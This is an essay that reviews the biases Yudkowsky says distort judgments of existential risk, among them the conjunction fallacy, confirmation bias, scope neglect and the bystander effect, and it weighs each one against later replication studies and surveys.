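The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management did something similar on a much larger scale. It had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own, so a fall of less than 4% in its holdings was enough to wipe it out. During a financial crisis in 1998, it began losing $100 million a day. Its founders later called the market conditions a "10-sigma event", meaning ten standard deviations from normal. On the usual bell curve, a day like that shouldn't happen once in the lifetime of the universe, so it is far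 more likely that the fund's model was wrong. This fits Taleb's explanation but doesn't prove it, because traders who profit in the good years may have taken the risk knowingly.

Hindsight also makes people underestimate how much work it takes to prevent a disaster. Engineers had warning signs about the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Yudkowsky argues that, without knowing which part would fail, they would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious to prevent the accident.

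### When more detail sounds more likely

People usually imagine a future disaster as a specific story, with a cause and a sequence of events. Each added detail makes the story less probable, because two things can't both happen more often than one of them does. Judging the combination more likely than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

The best-known example is Linda, an invented philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. In one study, 89% of 88 undergraduates thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. When Yudkowsky posted a draft of this section to a mailing list, one member objected that people reading the two statements side by side would take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist (Loosemore, 2006, *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*). On that reading, the students' answer could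 be sensible.

A bet on a die avoids this problem. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which they would roll 20 times. Students picked a sequence and won $25 if it turned up on successive rolls. Two of the choices were RGRRR and GRGRRR, where R is red and G is green. At any given position in the rolls, the probabilities are

RGRRR: (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) = 2/243 ≈ 0.82%

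GRGRRR: (2/3) × 2/243 = 4/729 ≈ 0.55%

The longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra green in front, so anyone who rolls it has also rolled the shorter one. But 65% of the 125 students playing for real money bet on the longer sequence. It has a higher proportion of greens, which makes it look more like the output of a mostly green die. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another group the arguments for each sequence, 76% recognized the correct one.

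Ludwin-Peery (2020), in *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, replicated the die result in three preregistered samples, although those participants estimated percentages instead of betting. The fallacy did not appear in either sample given another of the original problems, about a runner called Peter. People who made large errors on one type of problem often didn't on another, so the fallacy may have several causes.

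Researchers have long argued about whether the conjunction fallacy disappears when people count cases instead of judging probabilities. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig thought that it did, and that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as the two groups added together. He and Kahneman tested this in 2001, with mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people, who each saw only one version of the question. Asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, people guessed 10 on average. The average was 19 for "bank tellers and feminists", and 20 when the wording ruled out adding the groups together. But the same test with an invented man called James showed no fallacy.

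Counting seems to help more when the same person answers all the questions. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) cites earlier studies of a similar problem in which 22% of people committed the fallacy when counting, compared with 70% when rating probabilities and 87% when ranking statements. Someone who has just written down 10 bank tellers can see that there can't be 19 feminist bank tellers, but the people in the study by Chandrashekar and colleagues couldn't make that comparison.

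People reading a forecast usually have nothing to compare it with either. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of professional analysts rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group rated the probability of a break *and* a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher figures. Loosemore replied to experiments of this kind too, arguing that the longer version includes a cause the first group may not have thought of. That may well be what happens, but an estimate of the simpler event should cover every possible cause, including ones nobody mentioned.

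Discussion may reduce the conjunction fallacy more than prize money does. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* found fewer errors on the Linda problem with mild incentives, and far fewer when people could consult each other, especially in groups of three. In the die problem, 62% of students chose the longer sequence when the bet was hypothetical, and real money didn't help. A committee whose members compare estimates therefore has some protection against the fallacy, provided they notice that one scenario is part of another.

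The same arithmetic applies to reassurances. Yudkowsky imagines someone who dismisses a danger because a UN commission will develop the technology first, keep it from spreading until a defence exists, and so on. If safety depends on seven independent things all going right, each with 90% probability, the chance that they all do is 0.9^7, or about 48%. If instead any one of seven independent safeguards would be enough, and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all seven fail is one in ten million. A list of reasons not to worry is therefore much more reassuring if only one of them has to hold than if they all do.

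Yudkowsky had made this kind of mistake himself. He recalls inventing detailed scenarios without realizing that each detail made them less likely. He also once put the chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025 at 90%, with the probability peaking in 2018. By the time he wrote the chapter, this forecast seemed to him "complete gibberish" because he couldn't say where the numbers had come from. The period still had well over a decade to run, and the numbers would have been just as baseless if AI had arrived on schedule.

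## Why people discount or ignore a danger they have heard of

When the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a fission chain reaction could power a nuclear weapon, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" According to Yudkowsky, Fermi thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating. Szilard had just described the danger, so Fermi didn't need to imagine it himself. Several of the errors that Yudkowsky's chapter describes occur at this later stage, when people judge a danger that someone else has already named.

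### Harder questions for unwelcome answers

People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already think, a habit psychologists call *confirmation bias*. In 1960 Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspected "numbers going up by two" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and confidently announce the wrong rule. Wason's rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Trying 1-2-50 would have shown that "going up by two" was too narrow, but people mostly tested sets they expected to fit. Only 21% found the rule, and Yudkowsky puts the usual success rate in later repetitions at around 20%.

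The people in that experiment didn't care what the rule was, but people who want a particular answer tend to be more biased. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich has written that people ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a conclusion they like, but whether it compels them to believe one they dislike. Taber and Lodge (2000) tested this on students who read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking arguments they disagreed with (*disconfirmation bias*), and reading a balanced set of arguments left them further apart. Those who knew most about politics were more prone to both effects, since they had more knowledge to use against opposing arguments.

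Human extinction is a very unwelcome conclusion, so people may search much harder for reasons why it won't happen than for reasons why it might. Scientists who assess a risk can do the same, checking their equations a little harder whenever the result looks bad. Anyone who relies on a paper that calls a catastrophe impossible is trusting that its authors didn't do this. Yudkowsky also warns that if merely suggesting an existential risk were enough to shut down a project, scientists would stop making such suggestions. He says he doesn't know how to solve this problem.

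Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report a result that resembles Taber and Lodge's finding about knowledgeable people. They surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book that Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk from AI and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. But the experts had probably heard the arguments before, and if so had little reason to change their estimates. The audience had also chosen to come, and its median estimate afterwards was 70%, so it was not representative of the public.

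### Why a useful technology seems safe

Many people who accept that a technology carries some risk seem to judge how much partly by how they feel about it in general, a shortcut psychologists call the *affect heuristic*. Finucane and colleagues (2000) gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Learning that the benefits were large made people think the risks were smaller, although the information had no logical bearing on them. In a separate experiment, people in a hurry linked high benefit with low risk even more strongly.

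In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Each person rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives for risk and benefit on ten-point scales, read a short text about each one, and rated them again. The table gives the average change in the rating that the text did *not* discuss.

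| What the text stressed | Change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| High risks | Benefits down 1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefits up 0.74 |
| High benefits | Risks down 0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risks down 0.14 |

The original finding held up except when the text stressed low benefits, which was expected to make the technologies seem riskier but didn't. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may have some sense of how the world works, since a useless technology is unlikely to be very dangerous. They also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings are the cause, since people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

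A developer who describes only a technology's benefits can make it look safer. Yudkowsky linked benefits with safety on his own. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from artificial intelligence, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After studying the problems in detail, he expected the same benefits but worried most about the technologies with the greatest potential benefits. A 2001 study found a similar difference among financial analysts. They rated unfamiliar stocks as either good all round (high return, low risk) or bad all round, but among stocks they knew well, they expected higher returns from the riskier ones.

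### 2,000 birds or 200,000

Feelings are also a poor guide to quantity. In one study, people rated their support for buying airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Equipment that would save 150 lives scored 10.4, and equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives scored 13.6. The second purchase saves three fewer people, but 98% sounds like nearly everything, while it is hard to say whether 150 is a lot.

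Psychologists call this insensitivity *scope neglect*. In the best-known example, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked three groups of people how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. That is 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

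Kahneman and two colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and offer a sum that matches how the picture makes them feel. Others have suggested that people pay for the satisfaction of having helped, or have a fixed amount in mind for "the environment". Limited budgets can't fully explain the result, because although few people could pay a hundred times $80, the first group could easily have offered less.

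Desvousges and colleagues, though, were testing whether economists can value environmental damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it. Each person saw only one number of birds, and nobody had to hand over any money. One can therefore blame the method and read the dollar figures as a general attitude to dying birds rather than as real prices. On that reading, the survey doesn't show what people would do with a real budget and all three numbers in front of them.

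Similar results turn up when human lives are at stake. In a survey on chlorinated drinking water, the stated risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, and the amount people would pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23. That is an average of about $4 more for each tenfold increase in deaths. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral, and he expects people to become only slightly more determined to stop a risk when it grows from 10 million deaths to 100 million.

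Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should become society's highest priority. To draw attention to the scale of extinction, they first asked some participants the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. These participants gave a median answer of 9.5% for extinction, compared with 20% among the rest. The comparison evidently made them notice the difference in scale. But when both groups then weighed extinction prevention against healthcare, education and three other causes, their priorities were almost the same.

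### Waiting for someone else to move

People can also take a danger seriously and still do nothing because nobody else is doing anything. Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75% went to report it. With three people in the room, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. If each of the three had been as ready to act as a person alone, the chance of at least one report would have been

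1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%.

When the other two people were actors told to ignore the smoke, the figure fell to 10%, or one person out of ten, according to a passage from Darley and Latané that Alex (2008) quotes in *The Smoke-Filled Room* on the blog Weird Universe. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes, opened the window and carried on with their questionnaires for the full six minutes.

Psychologists usually explain this *bystander effect* in two ways. Each person may feel less responsible when others could act (diffusion of responsibility). People who aren't sure whether something is an emergency also check how others are reacting while trying to appear calm themselves, so everyone sees a room full of calm people (pluralistic ignorance). Selfishness wouldn't explain the smoke experiment, because the people who sat still were in danger too.

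Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the situation was plainly dangerous. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in *The Psychologist*, a man became violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of people who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with somebody else. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

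Evidence from street cameras is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. They note that they didn't test whether an individual is less likely to help in a crowd. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, so the victim usually got help even though most bystanders gave none.

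The camera footage doesn't settle whether danger makes the difference. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* cites a study of real incidents in which the level of danger had no bearing on whether people intervened. But a street fight is easy to recognise, while a catastrophe that experts argue about is ambiguous, much like smoke coming under a door. Dealing with a catastrophe may also take more than three or four volunteers. People sometimes ask Yudkowsky why, if some existential risk is real, more people aren't doing something about it. One of his several answers is that many people may be asking the same question and waiting to see who acts first.

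### Extinction as a story

Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky describes an error he had noticed himself. People who would never hurt a child, he writes, will hear about an existential risk and reply that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. The same people would take offence at a proposal to destroy Paris or kill every member of the US Democratic Party, though extinction includes both. He thinks very large numbers of deaths make people switch to a different mode of thinking, a "separate magisterium" that belongs to myths, prophecies and films, where a happy or sad ending is a matter of taste. He admitted that his evidence was only anecdotal and noted that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks, though he thought there should be.

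In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The first difference is four times the second in number of deaths, but Parfit thought the second was greater because only extinction rules out everyone who might have lived later.

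Schubert and colleagues randomly gave people different versions of the question. The table shows the share who sided with Parfit among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
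| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Among 28 people who were devoted to reducing existential risk and answered the version with no prompt, 86% sided with Parfit.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the victims and think little about the future unless something reminds them of it. This fits poorly with the idea that deaths stop seeming bad once there are enough of them. Most people in these experiments treated extinction as a very large disaster, as Yudkowsky wanted them to. It also isn't clear that they made any error, because whether lives that never begin count as a loss is a moral question, and a person can answer no without misjudging any fact.

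A minority fit Yudkowsky's description. In the three surveys by Coleman and colleagues, between 66% and 70% of people said extinction within the next century would be bad. Between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. It is unclear from those answers whether respondents were thinking of myths or films, or had considered the matter and reached a bleak view of humanity.

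Most people accept that humanity could go extinct. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. For preventing extinction to become society's top priority, the median American said the chance would have to be 30%, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. In another survey, Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight causes, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million deaths on average, more than six times the toll of the Second World War.

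Coleman and colleagues wondered whether people didn't know how to weigh a small chance against a large loss, so they gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the two. The training cut participants' median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5% but didn't change their priorities. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but this is hard to reconcile with a difference between their own experiments. People leaned slightly towards extinction prevention in the experiment about the city and slightly towards the other causes in the training experiment, whether or not they had received the training. The questions came in a different order, which may be enough to explain the change.

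People can give preventing extinction a low priority without being biased. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who come to believe in a risk of extinction have reason to become more impatient. If there is a 1% chance each year that humanity will end, a benefit due in 50 years has only about a 61% chance of reaching anyone. On this account, believing in the danger may lead a person to do less about it, because spending now for the sake of the future, including spending to prevent extinction, looks less worthwhile.

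### Accusing other people of bias

Yudkowsky worried that a reader who had learned the chapter's long list of errors could find one to fit almost anybody. After describing Taber and Lodge's experiments, which confirmed all six of their hypotheses, he imagines a reader replying that the result just shows the researchers' own confirmation bias. If a reader does respond this way, he writes, he has harmed them by giving them one more way to avoid changing their mind.

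Yudkowsky asks anyone who accuses someone of a psychological error to show first that the person has the facts wrong. If the facts are right, the psychology doesn't matter. A critic might rightly call a novel about an asteroid strike immature and gloomy, but estimating the yearly chance of a real strike requires astronomy. The writer Joel Garreau seemed to find a slow rise in machine intelligence a more sophisticated idea than a sudden one, and Yudkowsky similarly replies that the speed of the rise is a technical question.

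Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site, did roughly what Yudkowsky warns against when it reviewed his 2025 book with Soares. The review calls the AI industry's haste reckless and attributes it to self-serving bias, optimism, and reluctance to abandon money already spent, but it declines to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone. If the danger is negligible, going ahead isn't reckless, however biased the executives may be. One could argue that disagreement among experts is reason enough to slow down, but that argument is about the risk and would be just as good if the executives had no biases.

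Someone who finds the worry absurd can use the chapter in the same way. The people who fear AI may have watched too many films about killer robots, and they may mostly read each other, but they could still be right. Pointing out a conjunction fallacy is more useful, because the critic has to list the details that make a scenario improbable, and both sides can then argue about them.

Yudkowsky doesn't follow his own rule strictly. When he treats an expert's "a million to one" as something like 20 to 1, he is relying on how often confident people turn out to be wrong, without having found a mistake in that expert's work. Most readers can't check the physics, so they need some discount of this kind. It is fair as long as they apply it to everyone, putting a little less trust both in experts who rule out a catastrophe and in those who are sure one is coming, including Yudkowsky.
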